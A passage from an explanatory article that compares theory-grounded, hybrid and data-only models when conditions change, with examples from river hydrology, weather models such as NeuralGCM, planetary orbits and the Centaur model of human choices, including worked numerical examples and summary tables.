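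Suppose two cells hold 6 mm and 4 mm of water, and 10 mm of rain falls. The network sends 3 mm of the rain to the first cell and 7 mm to the second, and moves half of the first cell's old water to the second. The cells now hold 6 mm and 14 mm. If the first cell releases nothing and the second releases a quarter of its water, 3.5 mm flows out and 16.5 mm stays. These add up to 20 mm, the same as the initial water plus the rain. Training can change the shares, but no choice of parameters can create or destroy water.

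This guarantee helped greatly in a task where it almost determined the answer. Hoedt and colleagues trained networks to add two marked numbers from a list of 100 numbers between 0 and 0.5. On numbers up to 5, the mean squared error was 0.8 for the mass-conserving LSTM and 21.4 for an ordinary LSTM.

For rivers, it helped much less. The researchers compared models on 447 river basins, using the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency:

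NSE = 1 − (mean squared error ÷ variance of the measured flow)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the average flow scores 0. The median score was 0.744 for the mass-conserving LSTM, 0.763 for the ordinary LSTM and 0.676 for the best process model. The mass-conserving LSTM was slightly better on the highest flows, which it underestimated by 14.7%, compared with 15.7% for the ordinary LSTM.

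One possible reason is that the law rules out very little here. Much of the rain evaporates before it reaches the river, so the network must be able to hold water back. It can keep any excess in one cell indefinitely, so it can predict almost any flow as long as it never releases more water than it has received. Rainfall records also contain errors. If the gauges miss part of a storm, a model that conserves the recorded rain may have to predict too little flow.

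The design does make the network easier to interpret. In one basin, the combined content of several cells had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the amount of snow calculated by an established snow model, although the network had never received snow data. Ordinary LSTMs can also learn to track snow, but their cell values can't be read directly as amounts of water.

### Adding a learned correction

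In a hybrid model, a process model does part of the calculation and a learned model does the rest. Researchers who study turbulence often use a simple form of this. To calculate the flow of air around a wing, engineers usually compute only the average flow and use a process model to estimate the stress that turbulent eddies exert on it. The hybrid adds a correction:

stress = process model's value + learned remainder

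The network learns to predict the difference between the process model's values and those from more detailed simulations. If the process model gives a stress of 8 and the detailed simulation gives 10, the network should output 2. Where the process model is accurate, the difference should be close to 0, so the network has less to learn than if it had to predict the stress without the process model.

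### NeuralGCM

NeuralGCM, a model of the atmosphere developed at Google, combines equations and learning within each step of a simulation. A conventional general circulation model (GCM) solves equations for the movement of air around the globe. It uses approximate formulas for processes that are too small for its grid, such as the formation of clouds. Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2024), in *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate*, kept the equations but replaced these formulas with a neural network. A forecast has five steps:

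1. An encoder with a learned correction converts weather data into the model's variables, which include wind, temperature, surface pressure and moisture.
2. The equations calculate how quickly each variable changes because of large-scale air movement, gravity and the Earth's rotation.
3. The network calculates the additional changes due to clouds, radiation, rain and small-scale movement. It handles one vertical column of air at a time, with the same weights for every column.
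4. A solver combines these changes and moves the simulated weather forward.
5. The model repeats steps 2 to 4 until the end of the forecast, and a decoder converts the result back into ordinary weather data.

Developers of earlier hybrids trained the network separately before inserting it into a GCM, which could make the simulation unstable. Kochkov and colleagues instead wrote the equations in software that can calculate gradients, which let them trace a forecast error back through hundreds of simulation steps and adjust the network to work with the equations. They started with 6-hour forecasts and gradually lengthened them to 5 days. They trained the forecasts to match ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a conventional model.

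The researchers tested NeuralGCM on 732 forecasts for 2020, a year they had kept out of the training data. For the first one to three days, NeuralGCM and the data-only model GraphCast had the lowest errors. Another version of NeuralGCM, which produces a set of possible forecasts, had lower errors than the equivalent system at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) for almost all variables and forecast lengths up to 15 days. The ECMWF system uses a process model.

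NeuralGCM also generalized better to later years. When Kochkov and colleagues trained both models on data up to 2017 and tested them on 2018 to 2022, GraphCast's errors grew as the test years got further from the training period, while NeuralGCM's showed no clear trend. They had expected NeuralGCM to do better because its network works on single columns of air, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of that restriction from the effect of the equations.

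The model had more trouble with climate simulations. In the 2023 preprint of the same paper, Kochkov and colleagues report that 22 of 37 simulations ran for 40 years without becoming unstable. These 22 reproduced the observed warming, but the researchers had supplied the historical sea temperatures, which already reflect much of that warming. When they raised the sea temperatures by 1 or 2 degrees, the model showed some of the expected responses. With a 4-degree increase, its response differed from what climate scientists expect.

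The laws of motion still apply in a warmer atmosphere, so this failure more likely comes from the learned part. Kochkov and colleagues also suspect that short weather forecasts contain too little information about some processes that matter for climate, such as how clouds respond to warming.

The original NeuralGCM could calculate only the difference between rain and evaporation. Yuval, Langmore and colleagues (2026), in *Neural general circulation models for modeling precipitation*, added a network that predicts rain and trained it on satellite measurements. Evaporation then follows from the conservation of water. For example, if a column of air exchanges water only with the surface and loses 2 mm in a day while 5 mm of rain falls, then 3 mm must have evaporated into it.

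For average rainfall between 2002 and 2014, the new model's error was 0.45 mm per day, compared with 0.74 mm for conventional climate models. Those years were part of the training data, but the error was similar in four later years that weren't. All 37 of the main 20-year simulations remained stable. However, the researchers had to train about 50 to 100 versions to find a model this stable.

The satellite measurements and ERA5 data used for training imply different amounts of water in the atmosphere, so a model that conserves water can't fit both exactly. The researchers chose to match ERA5's humidity less closely.

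In *Advancing Seasonal Prediction of Tropical Cyclone Activity*, Zhang, Rao and colleagues (2025) applied NeuralGCM to tropical cyclones over whole seasons.

### Pretraining on simulations

Researchers can also use a process model just to generate training examples. In the lake study by Jia and colleagues, pretraining the network on simulated temperatures helped a great deal when real measurements were scarce, but little when they were plentiful.

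Once training on real data begins, nothing protects what the network learned from the theory. Suppose the two-feature classifier first trains on simulations in which only the core feature predicts the answer, and ends with a core weight of 3 and a spurious weight of 0. It then trains on real data in which the two features always agree. Each step increases the spurious weight four times as much as it increases the core weight. After about 340 steps with a step size of 0.1, the classifier gives the wrong answer whenever the spurious feature reverses.

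Without pretraining, the model would fail this way after the first step. Pretraining therefore delays the model's use of the shortcut, so stopping training early could prevent it. But held-out data from the same source wouldn't show when to stop, since the shortcut works there too.

### When the learned part compensates for a wrong theory

A hybrid model's flexibility allows it to correct errors in its process model, but can also hide them. Suppose the true answer is 2x, but the process model predicts 5x. With enough data, the learned part can add −3x and make the total correct. The hybrid then scores well on held-out data even though its theory is wrong.

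The fault may appear only when conditions change. Suppose the training data cover values of x from 0 to 10, and beyond 10 the learned part simply keeps the value it had at 10. At x = 20, the right answer is 40, and the models predict:

| Model | Process part | Learned part | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid with the right theory (2x) | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Data-only model | none | 20 | 20 |
| Hybrid with the wrong theory (5x) | 100 | −30 | 70 |

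All three models are exactly right within the training range. Outside it, the hybrid with the wrong theory has a larger error than the model with no theory.

Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024), in *To bucket or not to bucket?*, studied this problem in hybrid models of British rivers. The process part represents an area as a set of "buckets", stores of water that fill and drain according to simple formulas. An LSTM adjusts the formulas' parameters over time.

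This can give the LSTM a lot of freedom. For example, a single bucket holding S mm of water might release S ÷ k each day. With 100 mm in it, it releases 5 mm if k is 20 and 10 mm if k is 10. If the LSTM can set k to any value of at least 1 each day, it can produce any flow up to the amount stored, so the formula barely limits its predictions, apart from conserving water.

When the researchers gave the hybrid implausible bucket structures, the LSTM could compensate for them, so accurate predictions of river flow were not evidence that the structure was right. With a well-tested structure, the LSTM operated the process model consistently, and the hybrid could recover quantities it hadn't been trained on, such as the amount of water in the soil. These estimates are useful to people who need to know more than the river's flow.

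*To bucket or not to bucket?* concludes that the hybrids in its case study could not outperform data-only models, and that their remaining advantage is access to such untrained quantities. A follow-up on extreme events, *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of hybrid hydrological models* (Acuna Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2024), found that hybrids performed about as well as LSTMs in most cases, with slightly lower errors in the most extreme ones.

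Developers can check whether the theory in a hybrid model contributes anything by retraining the model with a deliberately wrong process-based part, and again with none. If accuracy hardly changes, most of it probably comes from the learned part. They can also compare the hybrid's intermediate results, such as soil moisture, with independent measurements.

Removing theory from a finished design is a weaker test, because the other parts of the design may depend on it. When Hoedt and colleagues altered parts of their network so that it no longer conserved water, accuracy fell in a trial on five river basins. Yet across the 447 basins, the ordinary LSTM, which is not built to conserve anything, was more accurate than the mass-conserving one. The trial therefore shows that the redesigned network is less accurate without its water balance, but not that river models in general are.

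## How theory-grounded and data-only models fare when conditions change

If theory keeps spurious patterns out, theory-grounded models should outperform data-only models most clearly when conditions change. Studies of rivers, weather, planetary orbits and human choices provide evidence on this, and the results depend on what changes. Events larger than any in the training data test whether a model can extrapolate. Cases where two things stop occurring together test whether it relied on a shortcut, and a model can pass one of these tests but fail the other.

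### River flow in a warmer climate

Warmer air makes more water evaporate, so if rain and snow stay the same, less water should reach the rivers. Researchers can't yet compare projections for a much warmer climate with measurements, but they can check whether a model responds plausibly to warming.

Wi and Steinschneider (2024), in *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, extended a test they had introduced two years earlier. They give a trained model past weather with temperatures raised by up to 4 °C but rain and snow unchanged. In the first experiment, on 15 watersheds in California, three process models all predicted that a smaller share of the rain and snow would reach the rivers. An LSTM predicted a larger share in 6 of the 15, although it predicted past flows at least as accurately as the process models did.

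Adding theory to the LSTM had mixed results. Training it to predict both river flow and a process model's evaporation did not help. It learned the evaporation almost perfectly, but its flow predictions did not change accordingly. Using evaporation from one process model as an extra input removed every implausible increase, but using evaporation from the other two caused more of them. The helpful model's evaporation had the seasonal pattern closest to satellite-based estimates, so the quality of the theory probably mattered.

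More varied data helped too. An LSTM trained on 531 watersheds across the United States predicted increases in only 27 of them. Of those 27, 17 had some permanent snow or ice, which can add meltwater for a while.

The 2024 experiment also examined how much the flow changes, which exposed a shortcut involving potential evapotranspiration, the amount of water that soil and plants would lose to the air if they always had enough. One formula calculates this amount from temperature alone, while another also uses incoming solar energy. The two give similar results for past weather because warm seasons are also sunny. If the air warms by 4 °C and sunlight stays the same, the temperature-only formula overestimates the increase in potential evapotranspiration.

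Wi and Steinschneider compared six models on 212 watersheds around the Great Lakes. Three were process models. The others were an ordinary LSTM, the mass-conserving LSTM, and a new version of the mass-conserving LSTM that cannot lose more water than potential evapotranspiration allows. They trained each model once with each formula's potential evapotranspiration values among the inputs, then raised the temperatures by 4 °C. A model that has learned how evaporation works should lose less water with the energy formula's values.

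The process models responded differently to the two formulas. Their median flow fell by 17% to 25% with the temperature formula but by only 6% to 9% with the energy formula. The ordinary LSTM's flow fell by 20% with the energy formula and by a similar amount with the temperature formula. The mass-conserving LSTM also responded in much the same way to both. Only the version with the evaporation limit followed the process models in both cases. The shortcut was compatible with the law of conservation of mass, but not with the more specific limit on evaporation.

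The likely cause is confounding:

temperature ← sunlight → evaporation

Temperature also affects evaporation directly, so only part of the association is spurious. The LSTM was trained on 531 watersheds, including much warmer ones, and received sunlight as a separate input, but it still predicted a median fall in flow of 25% for 29 watersheds near the Great Lakes. Wi and Steinschneider compared pairs of watersheds with almost the same precipitation. When one was 4 °C warmer, its flow was about 20% lower on average and its potential evapotranspiration about 20% higher, but it also received about 9% more sunlight. With sunlight held fixed, the energy formula gives a median increase in potential evapotranspiration of only 11.5%. The LSTM had therefore learned the combined effect of higher temperature and more sunlight from the warmer watersheds.

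Testing on held-out data would not have revealed the fault. On watersheds outside the training set, all three learned models had median Kling–Gupta efficiencies above 0.71, where 1 is a perfect fit. Process models borrowed from nearby watersheds scored 0.54 to 0.58.

The experiment measures whether the models' results are plausible according to theory, not whether they are accurate. The process models calculate water loss from potential evapotranspiration, and the new LSTM has a limit based on it, so they agree partly because of how they were built. Separate evaporation estimates offer some support. The LSTM with the limit matched them about as well as the two best process models, which scored 0.79 to 0.80, while the mass-conserving LSTM scored 0.53 to 0.57. However, those estimates partly rely on the same energy formula.

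Wi and Steinschneider also acknowledge that raising only the temperature produces unusual combinations of weather. A learned model might respond badly because the inputs are unfamiliar, and real warming also changes humidity and rainfall. But the test needs to separate temperature from sunlight to detect a shortcut, because if both rose together, it would not distinguish a model that relies on sunlight from one that uses temperature in its place.

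The added limit fixed only part of the problem. Each learned model also takes as input a fixed description of the watershed, including its average temperature and dryness. When the researchers updated this description to match the warming, all three learned models predicted more flow in 15% to 40% of locations. The limit also counts all missing water as evaporation, which is wrong where people divert water or it seeps into deep groundwater.

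*Evaluating The Functional Realism Of Deep Learning Rainfall-Runoff Models* reports similar faults on a larger scale, in accurate LSTMs tested on 672 North American watersheds. In more than 70% of the watersheds fed mainly by rain, a brief rise in temperature raised the predicted flow even when no rain fell.

### Floods rarer than any in training

Data-only models did better when the change was in the size of floods. In *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) tested the common belief among hydrologists that such models become unreliable in extreme events. Using data from 498 American river basins, they trained the models only on years whose largest flood was no bigger than a five-year flood, and tested them on years with a bigger one. A five-year flood has a 20% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any year.

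They compared an ordinary LSTM, the mass-conserving LSTM and two models based on hydrological theory. The Sacramento model is a fairly simple model of water stored in the soil. The US National Water Model represents the movement of water over land and through rivers in more detail. Frame and colleagues report these median results for the years with rare floods:

| Model | Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency | Error in the highest 2% of flows |
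|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.81 | −17.4% |
| Mass-conserving LSTM | 0.77 | −24.1% |
| National Water Model | 0.67 | −20.4% |
| Sacramento model | 0.66 | −31.1% |

All four models underestimated the highest flows, the ordinary LSTM least. Its efficiency was higher than the 0.71 or 0.72 it achieved in ordinary test periods. This does not mean rare floods are easier to predict, because the measure divides the squared error by the variance of the flow, which is larger in wet years.

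The National Water Model was slightly better than the LSTM for floods expected once in 25 to 100 years. But the comparison is uneven because government scientists had calibrated the National Water Model on the years 2009 to 2013 without leaving out extreme floods. The Sacramento model is the fairer comparison because it had the same training years as the LSTMs. The journal has published a corrigendum to the paper, which is worth checking before relying on the exact figures.

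The mass-conserving LSTM beat both theory-based models, although all three have to account for all the water. Frame and colleagues conclude that the formulas in traditional models cause larger errors than faulty rainfall records can explain. But requiring the LSTM to conserve water made it less accurate. This surprised them, because they had expected conservation to help with unusually heavy rain, when an ordinary LSTM can fail to account for the excess.

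They argue that a constraint can only reduce the number of relationships a network can represent, so it is useful only if it helps training find a better solution. This is a reasonable account of their result, but "better" need not mean a closer fit to the training data. In the two-feature classifier, a constraint could remove the shortcut without improving that fit at all. Such a constraint would improve results on Frame's test only if some association from ordinary years changed during large floods.

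A separate limit on extrapolation comes from the LSTM's design. Each memory cell passes on a number between −1 and 1, called h, and the network usually combines these numbers in a weighted sum. The prediction therefore cannot exceed

b + Σ|w_k|

where b is a constant and w_k is the weight on cell k. If b is 5 mm a day and three cells have weights of 30, 20 and −10, the network can never predict more than 65 mm, however much rain falls. Training can raise this ceiling, but it has little reason to raise it far above the flows in the training data.

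Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, found that an LSTM trained on 196 Swiss watersheds could not predict flows above a ceiling well below the most extreme values in its training data. They attribute this not only to cells reaching their maximum but also to the gates that control how much each cell takes in and passes on. Hybrid models are less affected, and Acuña Espinoza and colleagues found that theirs could produce higher peak flows than an LSTM. An average over all floods rarer than the five-year flood may therefore understate how useful theory is for the very largest ones.

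### Rivers without measurements

Most process models need years of flow measurements from a river before they can predict its floods well, but many rivers have no gauge, especially in poorer countries. In *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (2024), Nearing, Cohen and colleagues tested whether a learned model could use measurements from other rivers instead. According to PreventionWeb's *AI could help predict floods where traditional methods struggle*, they trained it on data from 5,680 gauges to forecast daily flow up to seven days ahead.

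The learned model's flood forecasts five days ahead were at least as reliable as same-day estimates from the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), which uses a process model. The learned model also predicted five-year floods at least as accurately as GloFAS predicted one-year floods. The measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of warnings that were right with the share of floods that a model predicted.

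The test used places and years that the learned model had not trained on. GloFAS had an advantage because its test included some rivers and years that its developers had used for calibration. Recalibrating it for a fully equal test would have taken too much computing. The result is strong evidence for the learned forecasting system, but it does not show that every process model would do worse, because GloFAS is only one such model.

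Testing a learned model on new rivers also differs from testing it in a new climate, since it may have trained on similar rivers elsewhere. *HydroTuring* (2026) describes tests that use artificial weather, for which theory determines roughly how flow should respond. It applied 11 of them to a publicly released LSTM from the same family as Nearing and colleagues' model. The LSTM passed five and failed six. It correctly kept flow within the limits set by rainfall and predicted more flow in a wetter watershed. But when rain was added, it predicted 0.18 mm less daily flow afterwards.

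The model's response to warming had the right direction but was often too weak. Predicted flow fell by 0.088 units for each added unit of potential evapotranspiration, narrowly missing the test's minimum of 0.10. The test also used artificial inputs that represented an average watershed instead of a real one. The LSTM around the Great Lakes, by contrast, had responded too strongly. Learned river models evidently can err in either direction under warming, so developers cannot correct them all with one standard adjustment.

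### Record-breaking weather

Learned weather models now often have lower average errors than process models, which forecasters call numerical models. Two groups examined whether this advantage extends to unprecedented events. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied tropical cyclones stronger than any in a model's training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (released in 2025, published in *Science Advances* in 2026) found that process models gave better forecasts of record-breaking extremes. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) describes both studies as evidence of substantial shortcomings in learned models. These models may depend on conditions that are common in their training data.

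An event can also be rare without being especially strong. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) examined cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather, a learned model, predicted tracks better than numerical models overall but did worse on cyclones that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. This could happen because the model learned to predict that storms continue along typical paths, or simply because the training data contain few sudden turns.

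In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) dispute the conclusion about records, arguing that many reported weaknesses come from comparing single forecasts meant to estimate different quantities.

Suppose the weather on Monday leaves an 80% chance that Friday's highest temperature will be 36 °C and a 20% chance that it will be 42 °C, a record. A model trained to minimise squared error forecasts the average, 37.2 °C. A single run of a good process model forecasts one of the two outcomes, and one time in five it forecasts the record. Even if both models contain the same information about the weather, over many such Fridays the learned model has the smaller root-mean-square error, 2.4 °C against 3.4 °C, but misses every record.

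A fairer test uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that show the range of possible outcomes. A common score for them is the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = average of |X − y| − ½ × average of |X − X′|

X and X′ are forecasts drawn independently from the ensemble, and y is the observed value. Lower scores are better. In the example, an ensemble with the right probabilities scores 0.96 °C on average, while the single forecast of 37.2 °C scores 1.92 °C.

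Wessel and colleagues tested learned ensembles on extreme heat over land. The learned ensembles clearly outperformed the process-based ensemble of the European weather centre ECMWF in every region and at every forecast length tested. They also did better on record-breaking heat, and still did better when the researchers corrected the ECMWF ensemble statistically. The learned models missed fewer records, and measurements from weather stations confirmed the results.

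Results for tropical cyclones are more mixed. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* compares three recent learned ensembles, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 cyclones. The two operational models improved on the ECMWF ensemble in several respects, and their relative advantage in CRPS was larger near cyclones than over the whole globe. But the range of storm intensities in their forecasts stayed close to that in the ERA5 training data, and further training on the initial conditions of ECMWF's high-resolution forecasts made little difference. Any errors in ERA5's storm intensities could therefore carry over into the forecasts.

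These newer results weaken the case that learned models fail on record-breaking weather, but they do not fully resolve the concern Sun and colleagues raised. A temperature can be a record in one place and ordinary in another, so a model's training data may already include similar weather from elsewhere. Sun and colleagues call this "translocation" in the title of a later paper on Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024. A storm stronger than any other anywhere in the training data is a harder test. Failure on either kind of event does not by itself show that a model relies on a spurious feature, because a model that uses only core features may also be wrong about values outside its training data.

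### The force law behind planetary orbits

A model can also predict well without having learned the law that produces the data. The drug-design models, for example, placed ligands correctly until researchers altered the binding site. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) looks for this problem in planetary motion, where the law is known. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks.

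They trained a transformer to predict how planets move. It was about the size of GPT-2, an early language model, and received up to 20 billion tokens, the small units into which such models divide their data. Its predictions of the planets' paths were very accurate. The researchers then applied what they call an inductive bias probe:

1. Give the trained model a small amount of data for a new task, here the forces that act on planets.
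2. See which forces it predicts in cases those data do not cover.
3. Use symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind its predictions.

For a planet of mass m at distance r from a star of mass M, Newton's law gives a force of

F = G × M × m ÷ r²

where G is a constant. The formula recovered from the transformer made no physical sense.

Accurate paths do not require this law. A planet that orbits a single star follows an ellipse, so a model can work out the ellipse from past positions and continue along it. Kepler described orbits this way before Newton explained them. A model based on Newton's law instead calculates the acceleration at each moment and moves the planet forward:

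next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

In an ordinary solar system, a model that continues the planets' past ellipses gives almost the same predictions as a calculation from forces. The two would disagree if the star suddenly lost half its mass while a planet was on a circular orbit. The planet's speed would then equal the new escape speed, so it would leave on a parabola. The ellipse model would still predict an orbit, while the calculation from forces would be correct once someone entered the new mass.

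Vafa and colleagues did not test the transformer with a changed star. They first trained it to predict positions and tested it on forces only after further training. A failure on forces could therefore come partly from that further training, and the nonsensical law does not prove that the predicted paths would fail under new conditions. The researchers do report that models with better probe results perform better when adapted to new tasks that depend on the underlying law. The probe is therefore useful, but its results are weaker evidence than a direct test would provide.

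*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) connects the transformer's failure to inductive biases, the assumptions built into a model's design and training. In the title, Kepler stands for fitting geometric curves and Newton for the forces that cause the motion. A model that receives a long history of positions can easily fit a curve to it. If its design restricts it to the last few positions, it is more likely to learn a rule that calculates the next step from the current state. This restriction does not supply the law of gravity, but it guides what the model learns with a general idea from physics, that the present state of a system determines what happens next.

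### Predicting human choices

Theories of human behaviour are less exact than physics, but psychologists also build process models. One common model estimates how valuable each option seems to a person:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

It then calculates the probability of choosing option A over option B:

P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

The fitted parameters are α, the speed of learning, and β, the tendency to choose the option with the higher value. Suppose both options start with a value of 0.5, choosing A gives a reward of 1, α is 0.2 and β is 5. The value of A rises to 0.6, and the probability of choosing it again is 62%.

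Binz and colleagues made Centaur by further training a language model on records of psychology experiments, and presented it in *Nature* in July 2025. According to *Not Even Wrong* (2025), these records cover more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur predicted choices better than every specialised cognitive model in the comparison. The preprint called it the first true unified model of human cognition, a claim Binz and colleagues tempered in the published version.

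The measure was the negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. A perfect model scores 0, and guessing between two options scores 0.69. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports a score of 0.51 for Centaur on the two-step task, in which a first choice affects which options come next. Some people plan ahead in this task, while others repeat what earned a reward. When Centaur performed the task by itself, its simulated choices reproduced both groups and the people in between, which is better evidence than a good average score.

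In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested whether Centaur relies on understanding the task. They removed the instructions from some prompts and replaced them in others, and Centaur still predicted people's original choices well. They interpret this as evidence of a fundamental limit on its ability to understand instructions.

A person's earlier choices could explain part of this result. Suppose someone repeats the previous choice 80% of the time. A model that gives a probability of 80% to a repeat, and ignores everything else, scores

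−0.8 × ln 0.8 − 0.2 × ln 0.2 = 0.50

That is about as good as Centaur's score on the two-step task, though nobody has shown that Centaur uses this rule. People do have habits like these, so using them to predict behaviour is not necessarily a mistake. It becomes a shortcut when the goal is to predict how people will respond to new instructions.

Removing the instructions is a partial-input test, so it shows only that the remaining text contains clues. Replacing them is a stronger test, because a model that followed the new instructions should change its predictions. But the people in the data followed the original instructions, so the data do not show what they would have chosen under the new ones.

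Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* adds that Liu and Ding tested only four tasks and that Centaur still did best with its original context intact. Centaur also predicted choices in scenarios absent from its training, a result Liu and Ding do not address. Their critique therefore gives good reason to doubt that high scores prove understanding, but it does not show that cognitive models predict better when conditions change.

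Other critics point to behaviour that no person could produce. O'Grady (2025) reports that Centaur could recall far more digits than people can and gave superhuman reaction times. A cognitive model with a fixed memory limit would avoid the recall error.

### The comparisons side by side

Only the Great Lakes experiment both compares the two kinds of model and isolates a spurious pattern. It isolates the pattern by changing temperature while keeping sunlight the same. Liu and Ding's test can reveal reliance on clues other than the instructions, but it has no human answers for the changed instructions. The flood and weather comparisons mostly test extrapolation or transfer to new places, so their scores, good or bad, don't establish whether a model relies on a spurious pattern.

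| Field and study | What changed | Which model did better | By how much | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers, Wi and Steinschneider | 4 °C of warming with unchanged sunlight | Process models and the LSTM with an evaporation limit, judged by plausibility | Flow fell by 6% to 9% in process models and 20% in the ordinary LSTM | Spurious pattern |
| Rivers, Frame and colleagues | Floods rarer than those in training | Ordinary LSTM | Efficiency of 0.81, against 0.66 and 0.67 for theory-based models | Extrapolation |
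| Rivers, Nearing and colleagues | Rivers without gauges | Learned model | Forecasts five days ahead at least as reliable as GloFAS's same-day estimates | Transfer to new places |
| Weather, Sun and colleagues | Cyclones stronger than any in training | Learned models fell short | Substantial shortcomings | Extrapolation |
| Weather, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues | Record-breaking extremes, single forecasts | Process models | Ahead on records, though often behind on average | Extrapolation, mixed with the choice of score |
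| Weather, Wessel and colleagues | Record-breaking heat, ensembles | Learned models | Ahead in all regions and at all forecast lengths | Extrapolation at individual places |
| Weather, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* | 178 tropical cyclones, ensembles | Learned models in several respects | Larger relative gains near cyclones than worldwide | Forecasts of rare events |
| Orbits, Vafa and colleagues | New task, from positions to forces | Newton's law, the known right answer | The learned law made no physical sense | Whether the model learned the law |
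| Human choices, Liu and Ding | Instructions removed or replaced | No clear winner under the change | Centaur beat all specialised models with the original instructions | Reliance on clues other than the instructions |
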